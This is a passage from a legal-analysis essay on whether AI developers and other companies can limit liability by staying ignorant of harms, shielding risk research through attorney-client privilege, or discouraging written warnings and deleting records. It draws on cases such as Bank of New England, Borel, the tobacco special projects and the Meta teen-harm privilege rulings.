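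Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that blame for staying ignorant depends on whether the decision to do so was justified. Hellman thinks it is justified for some lawyers, and for some doctors who avoid finding out whether their patients are telling the truth. On this view, a developer might have a defense if it skipped a study because staff would have had to read users' private conversations, but a much weaker one if it did so to keep evidence from injured users.

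Sarch, as quoted in Webster (2021), accepts only a restricted form of the equal culpability thesis, in which willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when it involves a sufficiently culpable breach of a duty to inform oneself reasonably. The duty arises once a person suspects that what they are doing is dangerous or criminal. It applies to the developer that cancelled its trial after a bad pilot, but not to one whose managers suspected nothing.

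Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant* offers what may be a simpler explanation for why deliberate ignorance doesn't excuse people. It suggests that ignorance excuses someone only when it explains what they did. A shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking where they came from does so for the profit, not because he doesn't know they are stolen. By this reasoning a fox has no excuse, since it would have launched the chatbot even if it had known about the harm. But an ostrich launched partly because it didn't know, so Greenberg's argument doesn't obviously condemn it.

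### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

Jewell was an individual, whereas courts generally treat a company as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their work. The researchers at the developer whose managers asked not to hear bad results know those results, so in most civil claims courts would treat the company as knowing them too. The managers' request may still save the company money. In California, for example, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved, such as by authorizing or ratifying it.

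Courts find it harder to decide what a company knows when each employee has only part of the relevant information. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees as they divide work.

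Under this instruction, a developer would gain little by keeping its departments from sharing information. Suppose a researcher knows that heavy use made people in a pilot study lonelier, and an analyst knows that a new feature has doubled heavy use. The company would count as knowing both facts. It is less clear that it would count as knowing that the feature is making users lonelier. The two findings would give a jury evidence for that conclusion, but no employee has drawn it.

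Later courts have resisted the idea for this reason. In 2010, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a collective-knowledge instruction. It would have let a jury find that the company knew its claims for government money were false even if no employee did. In the same year, in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America*, Massachusetts's highest court considered the death of a nursing home resident who left through the front door in her wheelchair and fell down the steps. She wasn't wearing the security bracelet her doctor had ordered. Prosecutors wanted to combine the failings of several employees, but the court held that the company couldn't be guilty of manslaughter unless at least one employee was.

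Even in *Bank of New England*, the prosecution needed more than the employees' combined knowledge. It also had to prove that the bank acted willfully, which it could do by showing either that a particular employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

As a compromise, Sarch proposes that when employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant, a court could attribute the missing knowledge to the company itself. The company would then count as knowing of the danger if a manager had forbidden the researcher and the analyst to share their findings, but not if two departments simply never talked. But no rule for combining knowledge can make the developer without a research team count as knowing of the harm if none of its employees has learned anything about it.

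### Is there a duty to test?

Negligence law can hold that developer liable because it doesn't require actual knowledge of the risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed the lung diseases that killed him. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific research, and the court presumed they knew its findings. They also had to test their products, and more dangerous products required more research. The evidence tended to show that none of the manufacturers had ever tested how its products affected insulation workers.

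Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects negligence to work much the same way for AI. A court would require everyone who builds models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows. Ignorance of a common testing technique would be no excuse, although a developer wouldn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that few others used. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law if a criminal then used the model to build a destructive computer worm.

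However, courts disagree about whether failing to test is a wrong in its own right. A federal court in Minnesota rejected the idea in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device. It treated the duty to test as part of a manufacturer's other duties, such as designing the product properly and warning about its dangers, because failing to run a test can't by itself injure anyone. A plaintiff in such a court must show a defect in the product or the warning, and can use the lack of testing only to explain how the defect arose. *Borel* is more favorable to plaintiffs in principle, but it also concerned missing warnings, so the court didn't have to decide whether a failure to test would be enough for liability on its own.

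Borel's lawyers also had an advantage that few people suing an AI developer would have. Doctors had been publishing evidence that asbestos was dangerous for decades, so the lawyers could show what the manufacturers would have found if they had looked. The expert standard is powerful when outsiders have already studied a hazard, but an expert may know no more than the company did about a new hazard that nobody has studied.

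### What directors have to find out

Company directors have a separate duty to keep themselves informed. The Delaware Court of Chancery, whose decisions govern many of America's largest companies, described this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation of its payments to doctors. Directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information. Under the court's standard, they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and few lawsuits succeeded in the years that followed.

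*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty a greater threat to directors. Three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. The shareholder had obtained the board's minutes, and because they showed no regular discussion of food safety, the court inferred that the directors had made no real effort to monitor it. This gap in the records was the main evidence against the directors, although companies can usually hope to benefit from such gaps.

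A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer whose only product is an AI model and whose board never discusses whether it hurts people. This would give directors a reason to ask for research even if they suspected nothing. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight, which could affect managers who ask not to be told about risks.

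Still, directors can usually satisfy this duty by setting up a reporting system in good faith, even if it works badly. Shareholders also bring these lawsuits on behalf of the company, so any damages go to the company rather than to a user whom the chatbot harmed.

### Proving what a missing study would have found

An injured user who shows that the developer should have run a study still has to prove that the study would have prevented the injury. The study would have had to detect the harm, the developer would have had to respond with a warning or a design change, and the response would have had to protect this particular user. If each step was 75% likely once the previous one had happened, all three together would be 42% likely, and a civil plaintiff normally needs more than 50%. Courts in many states presume that people heed adequate warnings, which would remove the last step and raise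 the figure to 56%.

Detection is a serious obstacle when the harm is rare. If a chatbot gravely harmed one user in every thousand, a trial with a thousand users would have only about a 63% chance of including any victims, and a single victim wouldn't show that the chatbot was to blame. The developer could truthfully argue that the trial it should have run would probably have found nothing.

The developer could also argue that it would have acted the same way whatever the trial had found. The argument is logically good, since a study can't prevent harm if everyone ignores it, but it would be dangerous to make to a jury that was also considering punitive damages.

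California courts have dealt with missing evidence in two ways. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, an appeals court refused to recognize an independent duty to run long-term tests when only their unknown results could link the failure to test to the injury. But in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son had drowned, unseen, in a pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the legally required sign saying there wasn't one. A lifeguard might have saved them and would at least have been a witness, so the state's Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its failure hadn't caused the deaths.

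Two American law professors proposed comparable rules for toxic products in 1997. Margaret Berger would have made companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about risks, without requiring victims to prove that the product could cause their disease. Wendy Wagner would have shifted the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had neglected basic safety research. Courts have not generally adopted either idea. Either rule would remove much of the benefit of ignorance, but it could also make a chatbot developer pay for suicides that its product did not contribute to.

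Before proving causation, the user has to show which study a reasonable developer would have run. In 2024 Choi found little agreement on this in the AI field. The risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists broad aims such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment. According to the framework, experts don't agree on reliable ways to measure the risks.

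Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by customary care, the standard they apply to doctors. A developer would be liable only for departing from established practice, and could follow a minority school of thought. This would give developers clearer guidance and still hold them liable for obviously unacceptable conduct. But if nobody in the industry tested for loneliness, a developer that didn't test for it would have followed the custom. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, that developer could still be liable, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as the court did with the tugboats that had no radio.

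Rane answers this question more directly in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft article. The paradox is that developers, given time and resources, are best able to foresee how their systems will cause harm, but currently have the least incentive to do so. Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing an analysis of how its model behaves, with data and code that others can check. Evidence that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses would also count.

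Under this proposal, a developer that had never tested its model would have nothing to rebut the presumptions with. The proposal also avoids part of the problem that Polinsky and Shavell identified with compulsory publication. If courts applied only the presumptions, a developer that got bad results could stay silent and face the same presumptions as if it had never tested. However, Rane also wants regulators to require testing and publication, which would remove the option of staying silent. Even without that requirement, a plaintiff could obtain unpublished results in discovery, so a developer that expected bad results would still be safer not testing, unless it could keep the results from plaintiffs.

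## Can lawyers keep a company's risk research secret?

A company can try to keep its research results from plaintiffs by having its lawyers run the research. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications whose purpose is to obtain or give legal advice. It often covers the document that would hurt the company most in front of a jury, though it doesn't cover everything the company learns about a risk. It can also hide why a study changed or never took place.

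### How a study becomes a lawyer's study

Suppose the chatbot developer wants its loneliness trial to be privileged. Its research department can't simply commission the trial, so the company asks a law firm about its liability to lonely users. The firm hires the researchers under a contract stating that it needs their help to advise its client. The researchers send their drafts to the firm rather than the product team, and head each page with a phrase such as "prepared at the direction of counsel." The firm then tells a few executives what the results mean for the company's legal position. If an injured user sues, the company lists the report in a privilege log, which describes each document it is withholding. The user can ask a judge to read the report privately and decide whether it is privileged.

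Because the researchers aren't lawyers, this arrangement relies on *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended privilege to an accountant who worked for a law firm. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps a lawyer understand a client, but it said that privilege doesn't apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. A developer that wants to know whether to redesign its chatbot is seeking the researchers' advice, even if lawyers read the report first. Labeling the report as privileged doesn't make it so. In the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), the law professor David Levine explains that a court has to examine a communication's purpose and context.

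The Supreme Court set out what attorney-client privilege covers in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a subsidiary was making payments to foreign officials. Its general counsel sent its foreign managers a confidential questionnaire, and lawyers interviewed them and other employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who control a company's decisions, but the Supreme Court held that it could also cover what more junior employees told the lawyers. The Court added that the privilege protects communications but not the facts in them, so the government couldn't read a manager's answers but could ask him under oath whether he had paid anyone.

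Under this rule, the developer can't hide its chat logs by sending them to a law firm. The logs existed before the lawyers asked for them, and a plaintiff's own expert can analyze them. The participants' answers to questions about loneliness are harder to classify, because they exist only as a result of the trial. A plaintiff would call them facts, and the developer would reply that its lawyers collected them to give advice. The developer could also cite the federal rules. If it hired outside researchers because it expected litigation, and doesn't intend to call them as witnesses, a plaintiff normally can't question them, even about facts they know.

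The work-product rule, which covers material that a company or its representatives prepare for litigation, may also protect the report, but less firmly than privilege protects legal advice. A judge can order the company to hand over such material if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship, although lawyers' own opinions receive stronger protection. A plaintiff might well meet that test if the study used a version of the chatbot that no longer exists. Many courts also hold that the rule doesn't apply if the company would have prepared much the same document without expecting a lawsuit, so a developer's claim to protection is weaker the more it needs the study to run its business.

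Secrecy can hurt the company too, by making it harder to defend itself in court. Florida accuses OpenAI of testing too little, and the natural defense is to show the jury the tests. But a developer that uses a privileged report this way gives up the privilege for that report, and usually for related documents as well.

### The tobacco industry's special projects

For decades, American cigarette companies used lawyers to control research. In 1954 they announced they would fund independent work on smoking and health, through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists approved its ordinary grants. From the 1960s the council also ran "special projects," which the industry's lawyers helped choose and which bypassed the board. These projects often funded scientists whose work might help the companies in lawsuits or before Congress.

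According to notes of a 1981 meeting of industry lawyers, a project became a special project of the council if the council's scientific director liked it, and a "lawyers' special project" if he didn't. The notes also record why the lawyers had taken over some of the work: "We did not want it out in the open."

Judge H. Lee Sarokin quoted these notes in *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit over a smoker's death from lung cancer. He ordered the companies to produce special-project documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. The alleged fraud was that the companies had promised the public independent research while their lawyers steered it. An appeals court threw out the order later that year because the companies should have had a chance to answer the evidence of fraud. It also removed Sarokin from the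 case because his opinion gave the impression that he had already made up his mind.

Other courts reached similar conclusions after fuller hearings. In 1998 a Minnesota court made the companies hand over about 39,000 documents they had claimed were privileged. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in the federal government's civil racketeering case, found that the companies had deceived the public for half a century. She also found that lawyers told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted their papers, and protected themselves with "baseless assertions" of privilege. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

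The plaintiffs won the argument, but about thirty years after the special projects began. A manager who expects to retire in ten years may value that delay almost as much as permanent secrecy. The rulings also depended on the industry's public promise of independent research. A plaintiff would have a weaker argument against a company that had never made such a promise.

### Breach reports that nobody writes

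Companies that have been hacked face a more routine version of the same problem. They need a forensic firm to find out how the attackers got in, and they can expect their customers to sue. In 2015 a federal court allowed the retailer Target to withhold much of its investigative material because it had run two investigations, one for the business and one for its lawyers.

Capital One, a bank, was less successful. In 2019 a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank. Capital One already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant, and after the breach its law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, but the bank then shared it with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because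 the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without litigation. The following year another court ruled against Clark Hill, a law firm that had also been hacked. The report on that breach contained pages of advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The judge concluded that the firm had wanted the investigators' expertise in cybersecurity, not help with legal advice.

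In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods examined how lawyers work under such rulings. They interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted which employees could see the findings, and refused to share documents with insurers and regulators. Increasingly, lawyers told investigators not to write a final report at all.

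These instructions make sense after Capital One and Clark Hill, because they remove the features that the judges held against each company. But sharing a report with the employees who can repair the network makes it look like ordinary business. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conclude that hacked companies learn less from their breaches as a result. Their evidence is mostly what practitioners told them, so it can't establish how many later attacks a written report would have prevented.

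Insurers could discourage secrecy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim over an AI system. The policyholder would then lose money by not having a report, but sharing one might weaken its claim to privilege.

### Four documents at Meta

The most extensive recent dispute about privilege and risk research concerned lawyers' comments on research that Meta's own staff were doing. The lawyers hadn't commissioned the research, and the courts disagreed about whether plaintiffs could see the comments.

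In October 2022, the federal courts combined many lawsuits over social media and teenagers before one California judge. In four sets of messages to each other from November 2022 to July 2023, Meta's researchers mentioned what company lawyers had told them. The District of Columbia, which sued Meta separately, received the messages in discovery. Meta demanded them back in 2025, after the District pointed out that they might be privileged.

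In *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams describes the documents. In two of them, researchers pass on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another discusses lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The last concerns a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers see on Meta's platforms.

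The District argued that Meta had given up its privilege in 2021, when its head of global affairs publicly denied that it commissioned research and then buried the results. Williams disagreed, because the statement revealed no legal advice and Meta hadn't made it to gain an advantage in court. But on 23 October 2025 she ruled that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District, the exception also covers other misconduct that is fundamentally inconsistent with the adversary system, and the party invoking it needs to show only probable cause. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, because the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit" while Meta was already facing litigation. She did not decide whether Meta had done so.

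Meta called the messages routine and appropriate discussions with lawyers. Its spokesperson said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and she refused in January 2026. She said the company couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

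A week later Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the federal litigation, reached the opposite result on the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. (Berman dates the ruling to June 2026, but the passages appear to come from the January order.) Kang agreed that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, would not be privileged, but he found that nobody had destroyed anything. Two of the documents were about changing the proposal for a study called MYST, and the researchers had left the wording alone. In the third, the disputed messages didn't mention altering evidence, though staff had discussed with lawyers how to redesign the study. The fourth was a presentation that had been changed on the lawyers' advice, but Meta still had the earlier slides.

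Kang therefore ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the advice so that the plaintiffs could compare them. He denied their request for the advice itself, but let them ask again if the earlier versions did not exist. He also noted that the District's test for the exception differs from the federal one in California. The standard of proof may be part of the difference, since federal courts there have required proof that the exception more likely than not applies.

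On 15 January, a California state court in Los Angeles that was hearing similar cases ruled that lawyers' advice on how to direct future research, how to describe the research and whether to publish it is privileged. The privilege doesn't apply if the company destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could still tell a jury that Meta had changed or withheld research, but not what its lawyers had said about it.

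Meta asked the District's highest court for mandamus, an emergency order that would have cancelled Williams's rulings. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the court refused in July. The court said it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The refusal leaves Williams's order in force but does not fully endorse her reasoning, because the standard Meta had to meet was so demanding.

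In the federal litigation, the state attorneys general tried again to get the lawyers' messages about the slides. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) describes repeated attempts. In an order dated 18 May and made public in June, Kang told Meta to produce more versions of the presentation, including the original, but held that the messages were privileged.

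### What the jury saw

The messages about the slides came out three months later, for a different reason. Twenty-nine states were trying their case against Meta before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the district judge in charge of the federal litigation. They wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, who they said would testify that Meta "embedded lawyers in its research process" (MLex, 2026).

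On 21 August Gonzalez Rogers declined to bar all of that testimony. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, so there is no privilege in the first place and plaintiffs needn't show any crime or fraud. She would examine each communication separately, and she accepted that one exhibit was protected because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also gave an example of what plaintiffs could use when the advice is privileged. If a lawyer persuades a researcher to turn report "A" into report "A1," the conversation may stay secret, but the researcher can testify about what was in A, unless it was itself legal. (She doubted that Sattizahn's evidence was relevant anyway, because he had worked on virtual reality.)

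Four days later, during the trial, she overruled Kang and gave the states the full record of a chat from 7 July 2023. The chat's date and subject match those of the presentation document in the District's case. According to MLex (2026), Instagram staff were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. Lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw certain harmful content at 1.5 times the adult rate and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times. They also changed "worried" to "care deeply" in a statement about how teenagers and parents felt about social media.

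One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail to leaders who might have to testify. She also pasted a company lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" so that they created no litigation exposure for Mosseri or Eulenstein. Her guess is weak evidence of the lawyers' motive, but the instruction is much stronger evidence.

Mosseri testified that this was news to him and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that Francesco Fogu, the design director who oversaw the slides, said he was surprised because nobody had told him to "hide data from leadership" before. But Fogu also said he could give the leaders the figures orally, and that the slides linked to reports containing them. He credited the meeting with leading to Instagram's Teen Accounts, a set of protections Meta introduced in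 2024.

If Fogu is right, the lawyers made it harder to prove what the executives knew, but didn't keep the executives ignorant. Meta itself would normally count as knowing the figures anyway, because its staff had compiled them. But what a senior executive knew can matter separately, for example when a court in California considers punitive damages.

Gonzalez Rogers later approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and the 29 states, so an appeals court may never review her rulings on the chat. She raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the same hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In September a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and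 cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," the abbreviation used in privilege logs. The hats prove little about any particular document, and the order to recheck the 300 claims was not a finding that they were false.

### Is such advice routine?

Business groups had defended Meta's lawyers in January, when Meta asked the District's appeals court to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers advise companies every day on reducing litigation risk. Almost any such advice could make a plaintiff's case harder to prove. If that counts as obscuring liability, as Williams's first order suggested, the exception would cover much of what company lawyers do.

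The brief also criticizes Williams's second order, which called the messages direct evidence of consumer fraud. Plaintiffs often accuse companies of fraud, and the brief says she identified no link between these internal messages and anything Meta had told the public. It adds that she should have considered Meta's sworn evidence, as Kang did. The appeals court in *Haines* had made a similar complaint about Sarokin.

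The criticism of Williams's reasoning is persuasive. "Obfuscate" is vague, and a lawyer reading her order can't easily tell which edits are permissible. But the brief's account of routine advice fits the chat less well. Its examples are about imprecise language, such as a report that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, whereas the figures Meta's lawyers removed were measurements. The Chamber and NetChoice wrote their brief seven months before the chat became public, so they couldn't have explained that edit.

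They also warn that if companies can't rely on privilege, their staff will censor themselves instead of asking for advice. They cite *Upjohn*, in which the Supreme Court called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all." That may be true of a frank conversation with a lawyer, but it probably overstates how much the uncertainty matters when a company is deciding whether to run a test.

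In an earlier example, a developer chose not to test because testing and fixing would cost 5.5 on average, while not testing would cost 5. The difference came from the chance that a jury would reject the fix and award five times the remaining harm. Suppose juries did so only if they saw the developer's report. The developer would then test as long as it expected judges to keep the report secret more than one time in five. (This leaves out the drawback that a developer which hid its report would find it harder to show that it had tested at all.)

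### What the rulings mean for an AI developer

Suppose a user is already suing the chatbot developer, and a company lawyer objects to its research on loneliness. The lawyer might ask staff to cut a bad finding from a draft report, or to drop the questions about loneliness before the research trial begins. The four courts' reasoning would probably lead to these results.

| Court | Lawyer has a finding cut from a draft | Lawyer has the questions dropped beforehand |
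|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court (Williams) | Plaintiff may see the advice | Plaintiff may see the advice, since Williams objected to "block" too |
| Federal magistrate judge (Kang) | Advice stays secret if the company produces the earlier draft | Advice stays secret if the company produces the earlier trial plan |
| California state court | Advice stays secret unless the company destroys or conceals the finding | Advice stays secret, but plaintiff can point out that the trial left loneliness out |
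| Federal district judge (Gonzalez Rogers) | Advice is probably not privileged | Depends on whether the purpose was mainly legal or business |

Williams relied on the fact that Meta was already in litigation when it received the advice. A large AI developer with suits pending in several states will almost always meet that condition, but a small developer that nobody has sued could argue that its case is different from Meta's.

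Kang's approach gives a developer a good reason to keep every draft, because a lawyer can soften a report in private only if the harsher version remains available to plaintiffs. Plaintiffs can then show a jury both versions, which may be more damaging than the original finding alone. The state court's rule best suits a developer that would rather not study loneliness at all, because it expressly protects advice about future research.

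Gonzalez Rogers's approach is the hardest for a developer to avoid, since it doesn't depend on misconduct or a pending lawsuit. But she made these rulings from the bench about particular communications, and other judges don't have to follow them. A developer could also try to separate the two kinds of advice by having its lawyers write a legal opinion on the finished research instead of editing the drafts.

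A developer usually can't choose which of these courts will hear a case, and plaintiffs across the country may sue over the same research. Kang acknowledged that if the District made the four documents public, the dispute in his court might become pointless. If four courts each had an 80% chance of upholding a privilege claim and decided independently, the chance that all four would uphold it would be 41%. A cautious developer should therefore plan for the least favorable court.

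AI developers have met similar arguments in copyright cases. In a suit over the books that Meta used to train AI, the federal judge ordered Meta to submit documents for his private review, including some that the plaintiffs wanted under the crime-fraud exception (Chhabria, 2025). In a case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs asked why the company had deleted two datasets of books. OpenAI's lawyers said that all the reasons were privileged (Stein, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had waived the privilege by already giving one reason, that it wasn't using the datasets. A developer could face the same argument if it told a court that it dropped a safety study because of the cost, when its lawyers had also objected.

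Plaintiffs made the progress they did against Meta because its researchers had written proposals, slides and messages before or while the lawyers intervened. If a lawyer instead phones the head of research and advises against studying loneliness, a judge like Kang has no earlier draft to order the company to produce. A judge who took Gonzalez Rogers's view might let a plaintiff question the head of research about the call, but the plaintiff would first have to find out about it.

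## How do writing rules and deletion policies limit what a company is shown to have known?

A spoken warning leaves a plaintiff with much weaker evidence than an email. Suppose an engineer at the chatbot developer emails a manager on 3 March to say that the product seems to be cutting some users off from their friends, and a user is harmed in June. The email proves that the manager received the warning three months before the injury. If the engineer had given the warning in person, the plaintiff would have to find the engineer years later and rely on the engineer's memory of the conversation, which the manager might dispute. A company can keep such emails away from juries by training its staff not to write them, or by deleting them before anyone sues.

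### What one email can do

*The 6D effect*, an essay by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, argues that written warnings make companies more careful because managers know the warnings will come out in discovery if something goes wrong. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers." Casper thinks a single email can do this, especially one from an employee. He advises staff at risky companies to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and wants frontier AI companies to adopt explicit policies of documenting every discussion of risk.

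In the earlier example, a developer that was liable only for known, unfixed hazards paid nothing as long as it stayed ignorant, so it had no reason to test. Suppose a court would treat the engineer's email as knowledge if the warning proved correct. Even if the engineer had only a 2% chance of being right, ignoring the email would cost the developer 2 on average (a 2% chance of paying for harm of 100). Testing, and fixing the hazard if it existed, would cost 1.4, so the developer would now run the test.

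Casper's evidence is weaker than the logic. He cites three disputes, of which the Ford Pinto case fits best. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later cut to $3.5 million, after seeing evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The claims over London's Grenfell Tower fire ended in a settlement, so no court decided how much the ignored warnings mattered. A federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of *Hardwick v. 3M*, a case about "forever chemicals," in 2023 because the plaintiff couldn't show that any of the ten companies he had sued made the chemicals in his blood, but Casper describes the case as a ruling against 3M. In all three disputes, the complaint was that people had ignored warnings. Companies that respond to a warning are less likely to end up in court, so lawsuits are a poor place to look for the effect.

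In a comment on *The 6D effect*, an engineer who works on train systems describes an email pointing out that drivers could sound a train's horn more quietly than the regulations allowed. According to the engineer, new trains now have louder horns because the company doesn't want to defend that email in court, even though the louder horns annoy people living near the tracks and save no lives. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a company may respond to the legal risk a warning creates even when the physical risk is trivial.

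Another commenter doubts that the email adds much, because an engineer who is willing to testify can tell the jury about the conversation. If the company replied that no record of it existed, the plaintiff's lawyer would show the jury the policy that told staff not to make one. This is a good argument when the witness is willing, but many employees would rather not testify against their employer, and an email remains available after its author has left or changed their mind.

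### Training staff to write less

The legal guidance that Casper criticizes calls damaging records "bad documents" and recommends "safe communication." It treats the engineer's email to a supervisor as a risk partly because of the wording. An engineer may call a part "defective" because it missed an internal target, but to a product liability lawyer the word states what the plaintiff has to prove. Herrick's *It Only Takes One Document to Bring Down the House*, a law firm article, similarly warns that messages on Slack, Teams or WhatsApp are less informal than employees believe.

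Defenders of such guidance say that loose speculation misleads juries and is expensive to explain. One commenter on Casper's essay imagines a company that could prove a remark was harmless only by spending millions on lawyers, and so would pay a plaintiff who offered to settle for $250,000. Another recalls a company lawyer interrupting an email thread of wild guesses to remind everyone that a plaintiff could obtain it. The lawyer told anyone with direct knowledge of a real problem to report it under the communication policy.

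That second version is easier to defend because it leaves people a way to raise serious warnings. But most early warnings are speculation. Before the chatbot developer ran its trial, nobody there could have had direct knowledge that the product made users lonely. A rule against written guesses would have discouraged the messages most likely to lead to a study.

The costs also look small beside the possible benefit. If stray remarks led to one $250,000 settlement a year, the developer would take 240 years to pay out the $60 million that finding and fixing a single hazard saves in the earlier example. But the developer pays the whole settlement, while most of the saving goes to the victims unless the developer is strictly liable.

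Guidance on how to write warnings need not discourage people from writing them. Bloomberg Law's *Don't Be the Next Boeing* recommends that engineers, marketers and lawyers discuss a hazard together, and that the lawyers then help record how the company is dealing with it. A warning followed by a documented fix is good evidence of reasonable care. But the same practice also creates a careful record when a company can't fix the problem or has decided not to.

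### When a company may delete its records

Companies delete old records for ordinary reasons, including storage costs and the privacy of the people in them. The Supreme Court accepted a less innocent reason in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005). Andersen was the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. In October 2001, as the authorities began looking into Enron, Andersen's managers repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, and staff shredded large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding.

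The Court unanimously overturned the conviction, though by then Andersen had practically ceased to exist. It found the jury instructions flawed because they allowed a conviction even if Andersen sincerely believed it was acting lawfully, and didn't require any link to a particular proceeding the firm had in mind. It also observed that businesses commonly adopt document retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid one in ordinary circumstances.

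Under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, added by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a person who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, as long as the person was contemplating it. A manager who deleted evaluation results because a federal regulator might one day ask for them could therefore commit a crime before the regulator had shown any interest. But the section concerns matters within the authority of federal agencies, so it doesn't obviously cover records that a company destroys only to defeat a private lawsuit.

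In private lawsuits, the duty to keep records begins when a company should reasonably expect litigation. It must then issue a legal hold (an instruction to keep relevant records) and switch off automatic deletion for them. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), the judge decided that this duty had begun in April 2001, four months before Laura Zubulake filed a discrimination charge against the bank. By then, her colleagues had started heading emails about her "UBS Attorney Client Privilege," even though no lawyer had received them. A developer that labels a study "work product" risks a similar finding, because the label implies that it expected litigation.

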